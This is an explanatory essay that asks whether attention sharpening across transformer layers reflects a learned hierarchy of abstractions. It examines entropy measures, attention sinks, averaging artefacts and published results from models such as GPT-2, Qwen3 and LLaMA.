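# Does attention that sharpens from layer to layer show a hierarchy of learned abstractions?

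## What does the claim say, and what would have to be true for it to hold?

Transformers, the neural networks behind nearly all large language models and many image classifiers, pass a sequence of items, such as words or parts of an image, through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention lets every item gather information from the others in numerical shares. An attention map displays these shares. In some models, the maps show attention spread over many items in early layers and concentrated on a few in later ones. Many readers take this as evidence that the model has learned to start with broad context and build up to abstract concepts. Whether the maps support this depends on how attention works and on what "hierarchy" means.

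### How attention works

*Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word is one token, the sentence "The old cat slept because the old cat was ill" becomes ten tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applied the transformer to images by dividing them into square patches and treating each patch as a token. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels, cut into patches of 16 by 16, becomes a sequence of 196 tokens. The model adds one extra token that doesn't correspond to any part of the picture, and classifies the image from that token's final vector.

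Each layer contains several attention units, called heads, that work in parallel. A head multiplies the vector of every token by three learned matrices and so obtains a query, a key and a value. Queries and keys serve for matching. The value carries the information that will move if the match is good. For token *i*, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key of each token *j*, divides by the square root of the key's length *d*, and applies a function called softmax, which turns any list of scores into positive shares:

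$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d})}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d})}$$

The result is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*. Each weight lies between 0 and 1, and the weights from any one token sum to 1. The head then multiplies each token's value by the weight from token *i* to that token, adds up the products, and applies a further matrix to the sum to get its output for token *i*.

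Models that generate text usually allow a token to attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In the example, "slept" can draw on "The", "old", "cat" and itself. Suppose the four scaled scores are 0, 1, 2 and 0. Softmax turns them into weights of about 0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08. If all the scores were twice as large, "cat" would receive about 0.85, although the tokens would still rank in the same order. The sharpness of attention therefore depends on the size of the scores as well as on which token matches best. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of *d* because dot products tend to grow with the number of entries in the vectors, and they suspected that very large ones would saturate the softmax too much for the model to learn well.

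The layer adds a head's output to the token's existing vector, then adds the output of a feed-forward block, a small network that works on each token separately. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream. Information in it persists unless some layer removes it, so a head in layer 20 may still have access to the word "cat" itself and need not depend on what layers 1 to 19 computed from it.

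### From weights to a picture

An attention map is a table of all of one head's attention weights for one input, with a row for each attending token and a column for each token it attends to. Software shades the cells by weight. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* (2019), which studies the language model GPT-2, also draws the weights as lines between tokens, with thicker lines for larger weights. For images, researchers often take a single row, such as the classification token's weights on the patches, reshape it into a grid and lay it over the photograph as a heat map.

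The smallest of the three vision transformers that Dosovitskiy and colleagues describe has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention maps for every image. Most published pictures are averages or selections of such maps, and some are heavily processed. *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026), a study of models that take both pictures and text, starts with the attention from the name of a searched-for object to the image. It keeps only a band of layers (26 to 44 of 64 in one model), subtracts the attention from the rest of the prompt to the same places, sets negative results to zero and clips the highest values. It also blanks two fixed corners, which draw high weights whatever the image contains. These steps are reasonable for locating an object, but they are partly responsible for how tidy the finished picture looks.

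### The claim as five statements

The claim is that attention entropy, a measure of how widely a token spreads its attention, falls from earlier to later layers, and that this sharpening shows the model has learned a hierarchy of abstractions. *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical version, describing attention as shifting with depth "from broad contextual encoding to refined information compression". A property counts as abstract here to the extent that it holds across inputs that look different on the surface. Being a noun is more abstract than being the word "cat", and being the cause of an event is more abstract still.

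The argument has five links.

| What must be true | The question that tests it |
|---|---|
| 1. Attention sharpens with depth. | Does a sound measure of sharpness rise from layer to layer, and in which models? |
| 2. The sharpening concerns content and not a default target. | What besides abstraction can make attention sharpen? |
| 3. The model uses what it attends to. | Does the output change when researchers remove the sharply attended tokens? |
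| 4. Later layers carry more abstract properties. | Which properties become readable at which depth? |
| 5. Later layers compute these properties from the output of earlier layers. | Do later layers build on abstractions found by earlier ones? |

The last two rows describe the hierarchy itself. They concern the contents of the residual stream, which an attention map does not show. The first three rows must hold for the map to count as evidence. If one of them fails, the hierarchy may still exist, but the map is no longer a reason to believe in it. A model could build abstractions while its attention stays equally broad in every layer, or attend sharply in its last layers without building any.

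The least obvious of these conditions is that the sharpening must not come from heads attending to a default token. Elhage and colleagues describe heads that search the preceding text for an earlier occurrence of the current token. When there is none, the head attends to the first token and contributes nothing, which looks like perfect concentration on an attention map. A token that draws much attention but contributes little information is called an attention sink. If more heads fall back on such a token in later layers, average attention will sharpen with no change in what the model extracts from the text.

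A large attention weight also doesn't guarantee a large effect. A head multiplies each value by its weight, so a weight of 0.9 on a value close to zero moves almost nothing, and later layers may ignore what does arrive. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, report that researchers generally regard raw attention weights as unfaithful explanations of a model's behaviour. *LoopVL* (2026) finds that visual attention concentrates abruptly partway through a model, but adds that the measure identifies neither sinks nor causally important tokens. Nishat, Lehmann and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks*, write that lower entropy means more concentrated attention, "not better reasoning". They test separately whether the model depends on parts of the prompt, by blocking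 attention to those parts and measuring the change in the probability of the right answer.

The word "learned" adds the condition that training, and not the architecture alone, must have produced the pattern. The direct test is to take the same measurement on the same architecture with random weights. Another test is to vary the training. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained one small vision transformer under all eight combinations of three training techniques. Strongly local attention in the first layer, giving way to broader attention in higher layers, appeared only with CutMix, a technique that pastes a rectangle from one training image into another. In the four versions with CutMix, the most local head's average attention distance was at most 0.024 of the image diagonal. In the four without it,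 the distance was at least 0.210. Each version had only one training run, but the wide gap makes architecture an unlikely explanation for that particular pattern. In this pattern, however, attention spreads out with depth, and Santiago Toledo and Martínez call it a clear hierarchical structure.

### Two senses of hierarchy

People who say that a model has a hierarchy may mean one of two things. The weaker sense is ordered levels, where more abstract properties become readable in later layers. Researchers usually test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a layer's internal vectors. The stronger sense is composition, where later layers compute abstract properties from simpler ones that earlier layers detected.

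A model can have ordered levels without composition. Suppose that a probe on layer 2 can detect that "cat" is a noun, and that a probe at the word "ill" can detect that the sentence is about a sick animal only from layer 9 onwards. Abstraction then rises with depth, as the weaker sense requires. Suppose also that a single head in layer 9 produces the second result by attending from "ill" to "cat" and copying part of the original word vector, which is still present in the residual stream. The head doesn't use the noun label, so erasing the label from layer 2 would not change the result in layer 9, and the head could equally have been in layer 1. Listing the layers at which properties become readable therefore can't distinguish this model from one that builds each level on the last.

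A little algebra makes the difference exact. Ferrando and colleagues consider a toy transformer with two layers, each reduced to one matrix, W₁ and W₂, that acts on the residual stream. If the input is x, the final state of the stream is

$$x + xW_1 + xW_2 + xW_1W_2$$

The first term is the input passing straight through, and in the next two each layer acts on the input alone. Only in the last does the second layer work on what the first produced. Without composition, as Elhage and colleagues point out, a second layer of attention merely gives the model more heads. (Real heads have another way to compose, which the toy leaves out: the output of an earlier head can enter the queries and keys of a later one and so change where it attends.)

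Elhage and colleagues found a clear example of composition, which they call induction heads, in small two-layer models that contain only attention. In the cat sentence, a head in the first layer would attend from each token to the one before it and record what that earlier token was, so the first "cat" would carry a record that "old" preceded it. When the model reached the second "old", a head in the second layer would match that word against these records, attend to the first "cat" and raise the probability that "cat" comes next. Without the first head, the second could not find the first "cat".

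This is real composition, but sharpening would be a poor way to detect it. The first-layer head, which looks mostly one token back, is already sharply focused, so entropy need not fall between the two layers. Elhage and colleagues identified the mechanism from the weight matrices, by measuring how strongly the second head's keys draw on the first head's output, and checked it on repeated sequences of random tokens. They also reported that most heads in the model took part in no substantial composition, though a later correction to their calculation showed somewhat more.

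### Why the intuition points both ways

Even someone who accepts every link has to decide what a hierarchy should look like on a map, and here two familiar pictures conflict.

In vision, an edge occupies a few pixels, an eye a larger region and a face a larger one still, so if a system assembles objects from parts, its attention should widen from layer to layer. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that the average distance between a patch and the patches it attends to increases with depth. They likened this attention distance to the receptive field of a convolutional network (the area of the image that can influence a given unit). *Hierarchical Pre-Training of Vision Encoders with Large Language Model* (2026) likewise interprets scattered attention in higher layers as reflecting abstract, global concepts.

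In the other picture, attention works like a search for a friend in a crowd, which starts with the whole scene and ends on one face. Attention should then narrow from layer to layer, and in some models it does. *Seeing but Not Believing* (2025) shows that attention is almost uniform over the image in the first layer and that, in layers 16 to 26, it is concentrated on the region that contains the answer to a question. The paper concludes that the deep layers filter out irrelevant content.

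Both pictures are sensible, but if widening counts as evidence of hierarchy in one paper and narrowing does in the next, hardly any trend could count against hierarchy, and finding the expected one means little. Separating distance from spread resolves some of the conflict. A head that sends all its attention from "ill" to the first "cat" is sharp and far-reaching, while a head that divides its attention evenly among the last three words is diffuse and local. Attention could therefore become sharper and reach further in the same model. But a researcher testing for hierarchy would still have to say beforehand which measure should change, in which direction, and why abstraction would change it.

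### Where the reading came from

Researchers interpreted deeper layers as more abstract before transformers existed. The best-known source of this interpretation is work on convolutional networks, image models in which each unit takes its input from a small window of the layer below. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) traced the strongest responses of individual feature detectors back to the pixels that caused them. Layer 2 responded mostly to corners and edges, layer 3 to textures, layer 4 to dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 to whole objects. The paper called this the hierarchical nature of the features. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026), on a network for eye scans, still follows this convention and describes increasingly localised activity in deep layers as consistent with more abstract features.

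Vaswani and colleagues printed attention maps from their translation model, remarked that many heads seemed to follow the structure of sentences, and named interpretability as a possible side benefit of the design. Llion Jones, a co-author, built an early tool for viewing several heads at once. In *A Multiscale Visualization of Attention in the Transformer Model*, Vig (2019) extended it to show every layer and head of GPT-2 or of BERT, a widely studied language model from Google, on one screen. Around the same time, probing studies assigned word-level features to BERT's lower layers and meaning to its upper ones. In *Emergent effects of scaling on the functional hierarchies within large language models*, Bogdan (2025) reported that people often describe the transformer as a functional hierarchy. Attention maps from vision transformers are laid over photographs, much as the older pictures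 of features were.

Despite the resemblance, a feature visualisation shows what a unit responds to, while an attention map shows where a head collects information, whatever that information is. The architectures also differ. In a plain convolutional network, layer 5 receives only layer 4's output, and its units cover more of the image because each layer's window extends the reach of the ones before it. The design therefore guarantees both composition and wider coverage. A transformer has neither constraint. Its residual stream carries the input past every layer, and Dosovitskiy and colleagues found heads in the lowest layers that attend to most of the image.

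## How is sharpness measured, and how can the measure mislead?

### Entropy and distance

The usual measure of sharpness is attention entropy, which comes from information theory. For token *i* it is

$$H_i = -\sum_j a_{ij} \ln a_{ij}$$

where a weight of zero adds nothing to the sum. If all the attention goes to one token, the entropy is 0. If the attention spreads evenly over *N* tokens, the entropy reaches its maximum, ln *N*. In the cat sentence, the four weights from "slept" (0.08, 0.22, 0.61 and 0.08) give an entropy of 1.05, and doubling the scores lowers it to 0.51. Raising *e* to the power of the entropy converts it into an equivalent number of tokens, so 1.05 is as concentrated as an even split over 2.9 tokens, and 0.51 as an even split over 1.7.

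Entropy is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. For the same attention, the value in bits is 1.44 times as large. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) gives the average attention entropy of GPT-2 as 2.001 bits, which is 1.39 nats. Some papers also change the formula. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses the Rényi entropy of order 2, the negative logarithm of the sum of the squared weights, which gives large weights more influence. For "slept", this entropy is 0.83 nats, while the standard formula gives 1.05.

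Normalised entropy is *H* divided by its maximum, ln *N*, so it ranges from 0 to 1 for any number of tokens. For "slept" it is 0.76.

Attention distance measures how far away the attended tokens are:

$$D_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, d(i,j)$$

In text, *d* is the number of positions between the two tokens. In images it is the straight-line distance between two patches, which Santiago Toledo and Martínez divide by the diagonal of the patch grid. Researchers average either distance over many attending tokens to get a value for each head.

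Entropy and distance can disagree completely. Of the two heads at "ill" compared earlier, the sharp one, which attends to the first "cat", has an entropy of 0 and a distance of 7, while the diffuse, local one has an entropy of 1.10 and a distance of 2. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* found only a moderate correlation (0.61) between entropy and distance across the heads of GPT-2. The head with the greatest average distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41, because it attended to single words in repeated phrases that were often far apart.

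Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, where they sorted the tokens in a model's written reasoning by attention entropy. Low-entropy tokens attended to fewer positions, but those positions could be near or distant. A fall in entropy is therefore not evidence of a shift from local to global processing, or the reverse.

### How a sink passes for focus

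Suppose a token can attend to eight tokens and puts a weight of 0.93 on the first and 0.01 on each of the other seven. The entropy is 0.39 nats, or 0.19 after normalisation, which looks sharp. But if the first token is an attention sink, it contributes almost no information, and what the head does gather comes equally from the other seven. If we leave out the sink and rescale the other weights to sum to 1, each becomes 1/7. The entropy of these rescaled weights, called the content entropy, is ln 7, or 1.95 nats, which is the maximum for seven tokens.

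A short derivation connects the two numbers. Let *s* be the sink's share and let *b*ⱼ be the rescaled weights, so that every original weight outside the sink equals (1 − *s*)*b*ⱼ. Then

$$H = -s\ln s - \sum_j (1-s)\,b_j \ln\big[(1-s)\,b_j\big]$$

The logarithm of a product is a sum of logarithms, and the *b*ⱼ add up to 1, so this becomes

$$H = \underbrace{-s\ln s-(1-s)\ln(1-s)}_{h(s)} \;+\; (1-s)\underbrace{\Big(-\sum_j b_j\ln b_j\Big)}_{\text{content entropy}}$$

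Here *h*(*s*) is the entropy of the two-way split between the sink and everything else. In the example, *h*(*s*) is 0.25 and the content entropy adds 0.07 × 1.95 = 0.14, so the total entropy is 0.39.

The formula shows how much sharpening a growing sink can produce by itself. With eight tokens and perfectly even attention outside the sink, it gives:

| Sink's share | Entropy (nats) | Normalised entropy | Normalised content entropy |
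|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 1.00 |

Plotting the second or third column against depth would appear to show strong sharpening in a head that never became more selective. The opposite error is also possible. Suppose that in the next layer the sink's share drops to 0.2, one token gets 90 percent of the remaining attention, and the last 10 percent is spread evenly. The head has become far more selective, and its content entropy falls from 1.95 to 0.50, but its ordinary entropy rises from 0.39 to 0.90.

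*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) splits attention in the same way and treats 1 − *s* as a gate. When the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is roughly the weighted average of the other tokens' value vectors, scaled down by 1 − *s*. The sink's share therefore reflects how strongly a head contributes and content entropy reflects how selective it is, while ordinary entropy mixes the two.

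Sinks are common enough for this to matter. In GPT-2, 57 percent of attention went to the first token on average, and more than 97 percent in some heads, according to *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*. In *Sparse Growing Transformer*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that, in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, the heads with low entropy across 11 tasks mostly behaved as sinks. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) uses near-zero entropy to detect sinks anywhere in the sequence.

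*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (Dangal and Shakya, 2026) reports that entropy, calculated with the first token included, fell from 3.91 to 0.79 nats in the language model OPT-1.3B. The paper calls this consistent with "gradual, progressive refinement". That may be right, but a token that sees 256 others, puts 91 percent of its attention on a sink and spreads the rest evenly would also have an entropy of about 0.79, so the published average isn't enough to tell refinement from a sink.

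Sinks also distort measurements of how attention varies with distance. Dangal and Shakya tracked the average attention weight between tokens a fixed number of positions apart. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the weight at a distance of 100 jumped to about 3.7 times its value at a distance of 5. They excluded that point because, with their sampling, a distance of 100 landed on the first token.

Removing the sink can also mislead, because when the sink receives nearly all the attention, content entropy describes a tiny remainder that hardly affects the head's output. *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* therefore skips every token that places more than 90 percent of its attention on the first token. This rule would discard the eight-token example altogether. The rule is sensible, but in a layer where most tokens cross the threshold, the average depends on the few that don't.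 It helps to report the sink's share of attention alongside the content entropy. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) defines a suitable score, which measures how much attention the beginning-of-sequence token receives in each head and, averaged over heads, in each layer.

### The ceiling set by causal masking

In a model that generates text, causal masking hides later tokens, so each token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The eighth token can attend to 8 tokens, which limits its attention entropy to ln 8, or 2.08 nats. The limit for the 512th token is 6.24 nats. An entropy of 2 nats therefore means almost uniform attention at the eighth token but fairly concentrated attention at the 512th. For the same reason, longer prompts tend to raise the raw average entropy even if the model behaves no differently.

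Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Entropy- and Distance-Based Predictors From GPT-2 Attention Patterns Predict Reading Times*, tested whether GPT-2's attention helps to predict how long people spend on each word. Their statistical models failed to converge coherently on unadjusted entropy, so they left out the current token, rescaled the other weights and divided the entropy by its maximum for that position.

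The maximum possible entropy can also differ between models in the same study. Nishat and colleagues computed entropy over the whole prompt for two of their models, but only over the part containing the test puzzle for the third. They acknowledge that the maximum differs. The heights of different models' curves in their plots therefore can't be compared, although the rise and fall of each curve can still be interpreted.

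Within a single model, the ceiling usually can't create a trend with depth, because a token can attend to the same number of tokens in every layer. Models that restrict some layers to a window of recent tokens are an exception. The ceiling does matter when a paper compares prompts, positions or models.

Normalising fixes this only if the divisor is right. If the eighth token of a 512-token text attends evenly to the eight tokens available to it, its normalised entropy should be 1, but dividing by ln 512 gives 0.33. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), which uses entropy to choose heads for removal, avoids this error by excluding filler tokens and using the context length that the mask leaves. When a sink is removed, the divisor should likewise be ln(*N* − 1).

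Dividing entropy by its correct maximum can still overcorrect for context length. A token that splits its attention evenly between two others has an entropy of 0.69 nats in any context. The normalised value is 0.33 when 8 tokens are available and 0.11 when 512 are, so the same behaviour looks sharper in a longer prompt. Li and colleagues tried a variant that covers only the first 256 visible positions, which gives all later tokens the same maximum entropy but ignores their most recent context. The simplest remedy is to compare the same attending tokens, in the same inputs, at every layer.

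### Averaging the heads

To get one number for a layer, researchers average over its heads, and the result depends on whether they average the entropies or the attention maps. Suppose one head puts all its attention on "cat" and another puts all its attention on "slept". Each head has an entropy of 0, so the mean of their entropies is 0. If researchers average the maps first, "cat" and "slept" each receive 0.5, and the entropy is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats, which makes the attention look divided even though each head attends to only one word.

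Averaging the heads' attention weights before computing entropy never gives a lower result than averaging the heads' entropies. This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The function −*a* ln *a* is concave, meaning that its curve bends downwards, so its value at the average of several weights is at least as high as the average of its values at each weight. Summing over all the attended tokens gives the result. The two methods agree only if all heads have identical weights. The gap is largest when no two heads attend to the same token, and it then equals the natural logarithm of the number of heads, or 2.48 nats for a layer of 12 heads. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) proves that averaging inflates entropy in this situation.

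The same applies to averages over inputs. *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN* (2026), a study of a transformer for tabular data, warns that averaging attention matrices over inputs before computing entropy systematically overestimates the entropy.

The entropy of a map averaged over heads can fall from layer to layer because the heads increasingly attend to the same tokens, even if no individual head sharpens. If two heads each attend to a single token, different ones in layer 3 and the same one in layer 9, the entropy of their average drops from 0.69 to 0, although each head is perfectly sharp in both layers. A shared attention sink would have this effect. When heads specialise, the entropy of the average can stay high even as individual heads sharpen. *Training Vision Transformers to Focus* (2026) added two training objectives to DINOv2, a widely used vision transformer, and reports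 lower entropy within individual heads but high entropy in the averaged map, because the heads concentrated on different parts of the image.

The order doesn't always change a paper's conclusion. *Attention Maps Know When to Think* (2026) uses entropy to judge how difficult an image task is, and it selected the same layers and performed about as well with either order. Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai (2026), in *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models*, found a larger difference. Their method makes answers more factual by contrasting the final layer's predictions with those of an earlier layer. One version uses the earlier layer whose head-averaged map has the lowest entropy. In LLaMA-7B, using some individual heads instead of the average led to different layers. Using one of the three heads whose choices matched the average least often raised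 a score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 36.8 to 38.4 percent.

### Choices in published papers

Papers also differ in which tokens' attention they measure. Chen and colleagues use only the last token of the input, because the model predicts the next token from that position and because it saves computation. *Integral Transformer* (2025) does the same because the last token can attend to the most others. These reasons are fair, but in a 512-token prompt the last token accounts for only one of the attention map's 512 rows, and the other tokens may show a different pattern.

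| Paper | Attending tokens | First or special token | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* | All, except those mostly attending to the first | Dropped | Raw |
| Dangal and Shakya | All positions, averaged | Kept | Raw |
| Sakai and colleagues | The current position at each step | Kept | Raw |
| Chen and colleagues | Last token only | Kept | Normalised |
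| Li and colleagues | Each token of the response | Kept | Normalised |
| Oh and Schuler | Each token | First kept, current dropped | Normalised |
| Santiago Toledo and Martínez | All image patches | Classification token dropped | Normalised |

Only the GPT-2 study in the first row removes the first token because it acts as a sink. Santiago Toledo and Martínez drop the classification token because it has no place on the grid, and their procedure would not remove an ordinary patch that acted as a sink. Oh and Schuler offer an alternative that doesn't require identifying the sink beforehand. One version of their measure multiplies each weight by the length of the vector that the head would move from that token, then rescales. This reduces the weight on a sink whose value vector is near zero.

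Plotting software often fits the colour scale to each attention map's own range of weights, which can make nearly uniform attention look sharp. With 196 image patches, uniform attention gives each patch a weight of about 0.005. A map whose weights run from 0.004 to 0.006 is close to uniform, but on its own scale it shows as much contrast as a map whose weights run from 0 to 0.6. Summary charts can also mislead in this way. In *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, the panels that show how much attention each part of speech receives have different scales, according to the captions, so the same shade can stand for different amounts in two panels.

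### What a paper should report

A paper that claims attention sharpens across layers should give its entropy formula, the base of the logarithm and the number of tokens each measured position can attend to. It should measure the same attending tokens at every layer. For each layer, it should report the sink's share of attention separately from the content entropy, and state how it identified sinks and what proportion of tokens it excluded. It should compute entropy for each head and input before averaging, and show the spread across heads, because a mean of 0.5 can come from heads that are all moderately focused or from a mix of very sharp and very diffuse ones.

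If a paper makes a claim about local and global processing, it should also report attention distance, again with the sink removed. Its maps should share one colour scale across layers, and the caption should explain how the authors chose the heads and inputs. Everything except that explanation comes from the attention weights the researchers extracted to draw the maps.

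## Does attention sharpen with depth?

In several small language models, attention is broader in the first layer or two than near the end. It rarely narrows steadily in between, and in one model the first layer is the sharpest. In image models, the pattern depends on the training method. The studies measured different quantities on different tokens and tasks, so readers can compare the shapes of their curves but not the heights.

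### GPT-2 and its broad first layers

*Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model* measured the content entropy, which leaves out attention to the first token, of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small (12 layers of 12 heads) on 10,000 sentences from Wikipedia. Many heads in the first two layers had high entropy, and one of them spread its attention almost evenly over all the preceding words. In deeper layers, some heads linked only a few particular words. The head that follows repeated phrases, which reaches far back but focuses sharply, is in the sixth layer. Because the study presents entropy for each head without averaging by layer, it shows that broad heads are common in the first layers but doesn't establish that each layer is sharper than the one before.

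Heads in the opening layers gave the first token little attention, unlike many later heads. Including it would probably have made the later layers look even sharper, because of the attention sink rather than anything the heads selected.

Attention distance followed a different pattern. It was shortest in the third to fifth layers and longest in the deepest ones. The first two layers had longer distances than the next three, perhaps because a head that spreads its attention evenly covers distant words as well as near ones. Results from this model therefore give some support both to the view that attention narrows with depth and to the view that it reaches further.

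The study also recorded which words the heads attend to, which is more relevant to abstraction than either number. The five heads that gave the largest share of their attention to determiners, such as "the", were all in the first four layers, and the five that gave the largest share to proper nouns were all in the last three. Attention followed grammatical links, such as the one between a verb and its subject, most closely in the middle layers. But the head that matched these links best attended to the previous token, whatever it was. It scored 42 percent because neighbouring tokens in the sample had a 42 percent chance of being grammatically linked, so a head's attention can match a linguistic category without the head using that category.

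### Falls and rises in newer models

Chen and colleagues used attention entropy to look for heads that would benefit from extra computation during training. They measured it in Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B, which have 28 layers of 16 heads each, and in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers of 32 heads. The inputs were 100 examples from each of 11 tasks, including mathematics, programming and finding facts in long documents. The average input length per task ranged from 78 to 3,760 tokens. For each input, they calculated the normalised entropy of the last token's attention in every head, then averaged the values across the heads in each layer.

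In all three models, entropy changed in three phases. It dropped steeply in the shallow layers, rose gradually and fell again in the middle layers, then rose once more in the deep layers before a final decline just before the output. The pattern was much the same for all 11 tasks.

Chen and colleagues see this as evidence that layers specialise. Other researchers had already divided transformers into functional stages using probes, interventions on neurons and spectral analysis of internal vectors, but Chen and colleagues consider these methods indirect. They argue that attention entropy is "a direct measurement of attention uncertainty and contextual focus", and that its evidence of specialisation depends less on the choice of task or model.

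Entropy directly measures how concentrated attention is, but it is a poor measure of what a layer does. A head that always attends to the previous word and a head that always attends to the subject of the sentence both have an entropy of 0. A probe at least tests for a specific property. The measurements also include the sink, so the dips in the curve may mark layers where the last token puts more of its attention on a default target. The agreement between tasks doesn't show that the layers follow a fixed sequence of processing stages, because attending to the first token whatever the text would also produce it.

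Chen and colleagues describe entropy as a stable property of the architecture because the two Qwen3 models have very similar patterns across layers and heads, while LLaMA's pattern differs. The Qwen3 models share a layout, but they also come from the same developer and probably share much of their training data and method, so the comparison can't show which of these explains the similarity.

The researchers also trained a 16-layer model with 573 million parameters and tracked its entropy from the start. Early in training, entropy fell in every layer, and the order of the layers from broad to sharp stayed largely the same. The first layer's heads remained close to maximum entropy throughout, so part of the initial drop in this model's layer-by-layer profile reflects the first layer never becoming selective. Among the other layers, heads within the deep layers grew different from one another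 early in training, while those within the shallow layers did so gradually. One might expect the opposite order if each level of abstraction had to wait for the level below. But training adjusts all layers at once, so this is at most a weak argument against composition.

Adeseye and colleagues partly check these curves by recording attention at every step while four small models answered the questions in TruthfulQA. Two of the four, LLaMA-3.2-1B (in a version trained to follow instructions) and Qwen3-1.7B, also appear in the three-phase study. In LLaMA, the average attention entropy was 2.79 nats in the first layer, equivalent to an even split over about 16 tokens. It was down to 1.02 nats, or 2.8 tokens, in the third layer, back up to 2.74 nats in the eighth and down to 1.17 in the fourteenth. This agrees well with the fall, rise and fall that Chen and colleagues describe, even though the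 task and the measured tokens were different.

The apparent trend also depends on which layers a researcher chooses to display. In LLaMA, attention entropy halves between layers 1 and 16 but nearly triples between layers 3 and 8. Adeseye and colleagues describe the diffuse layers as "broad context collectors" and the focused ones as "refinement or decision layers". However, the two most focused layers are the third and the second, which is surprisingly early for decision layers.

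The other three models show no common pattern. Qwen3-1.7B fits the coarse-to-fine picture best, because its attention is broadest in layer 2 (3.15 nats) and sharpest in layer 25 of 28 (0.84 nats). Gemma-3-1B's attention is broadest in layer 9 and sharpest in layer 18 of 26. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B's is sharpest in layer 1 (1.20 nats) and broadest in layer 8 (2.45 nats).

Nishat and colleagues add a comparison between models that fail at a task and models that succeed. They used puzzles in which a few pairs of coloured grids demonstrate a rule, and the model must apply it to a new grid. They trained some versions of each model on small grids and others on large ones. To measure entropy, they chose two puzzles, one with small grids and one with large grids, that the models solved after training on large grids but failed after training on small ones.

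Qwen3-1.7B's attention entropy started at 4–4.4 nats and fell in the final layers. The curves were almost indistinguishable after the two kinds of training, so on these puzzles the model's attention sharpened in the same way whether it failed or succeeded. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its feed-forward blocks, entropy fell quickly from 5.5–6 nats to 2–3 and dropped again around layer 20.

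The third model, which has an encoder that reads the puzzle and a decoder that writes the answer, showed a clear difference in the decoder's attention to the new grid. After training on small grids, the entropy of this attention stayed between about 4.6 and 6.3 nats through much of the decoder. After training on large grids, it fell sharply from the middle layers onwards to about 1 nat. In this model, sharpening accompanied success, perhaps because the decoder had learned where to look in a large grid. But two hand-picked puzzles can't show how often this happens, and Nishat and colleagues warn that the small sample and the other differences between the models rule out general conclusions about architecture.

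### Masking the broadest heads

People who interpret sharpening as progress usually also assume that a sharply focused head does more important work than a diffuse one. Chen and colleagues tested something close to this assumption in Qwen3-0.6B. They picked four diffuse heads, whose normalised entropy stayed above 0.5 on all 11 tasks, and three focused heads, whose entropy stayed below 0.06. They then disabled each group and measured performance on five tasks, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They used four sets of other heads as controls.

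| Task | All heads active | High-entropy heads disabled | Low-entropy heads disabled | Range of the four controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 27.0 | 5.0 | 25.0 | 20.0–25.0 |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 32.0 | 7.0 | 29.0 | 27.0–37.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 50.5 | 18.0 | 46.0 | 45.5–50.5 |
| NarrativeQA (questions on long texts) | 13.7 | 11.0 | 14.2 | 12.2–14.5 |
| NIAH_MK (finding facts in long texts) | 81.0 | 69.0 | 80.0 | 72.0–84.0 |

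Disabling the four broad heads removed most of the model's mathematical ability, while disabling the three sharp ones made little difference. So low entropy did not indicate importance in this model. One reason is that the sharpest heads were mostly attention sinks. Selecting heads by content entropy might have excluded them.

The test doesn't show that broad attention is important in itself, because the high-entropy heads were also in the earliest layers. Three of the four are in layer 1 and the fourth is in layer 2, and damage there spreads to every later layer. The low-entropy heads are in layers 4, 25 and 28. The controls matched the number of heads and the number of layers but not the depth, and none of them disabled more than one head in layer 1. One control set includes the high-entropy head from layer 2, although Chen and colleagues say they drew the controls from the remaining heads.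 With that set disabled, the GSM8K score stayed at 32.0, so the three heads in layer 1 probably account for most of the damage.

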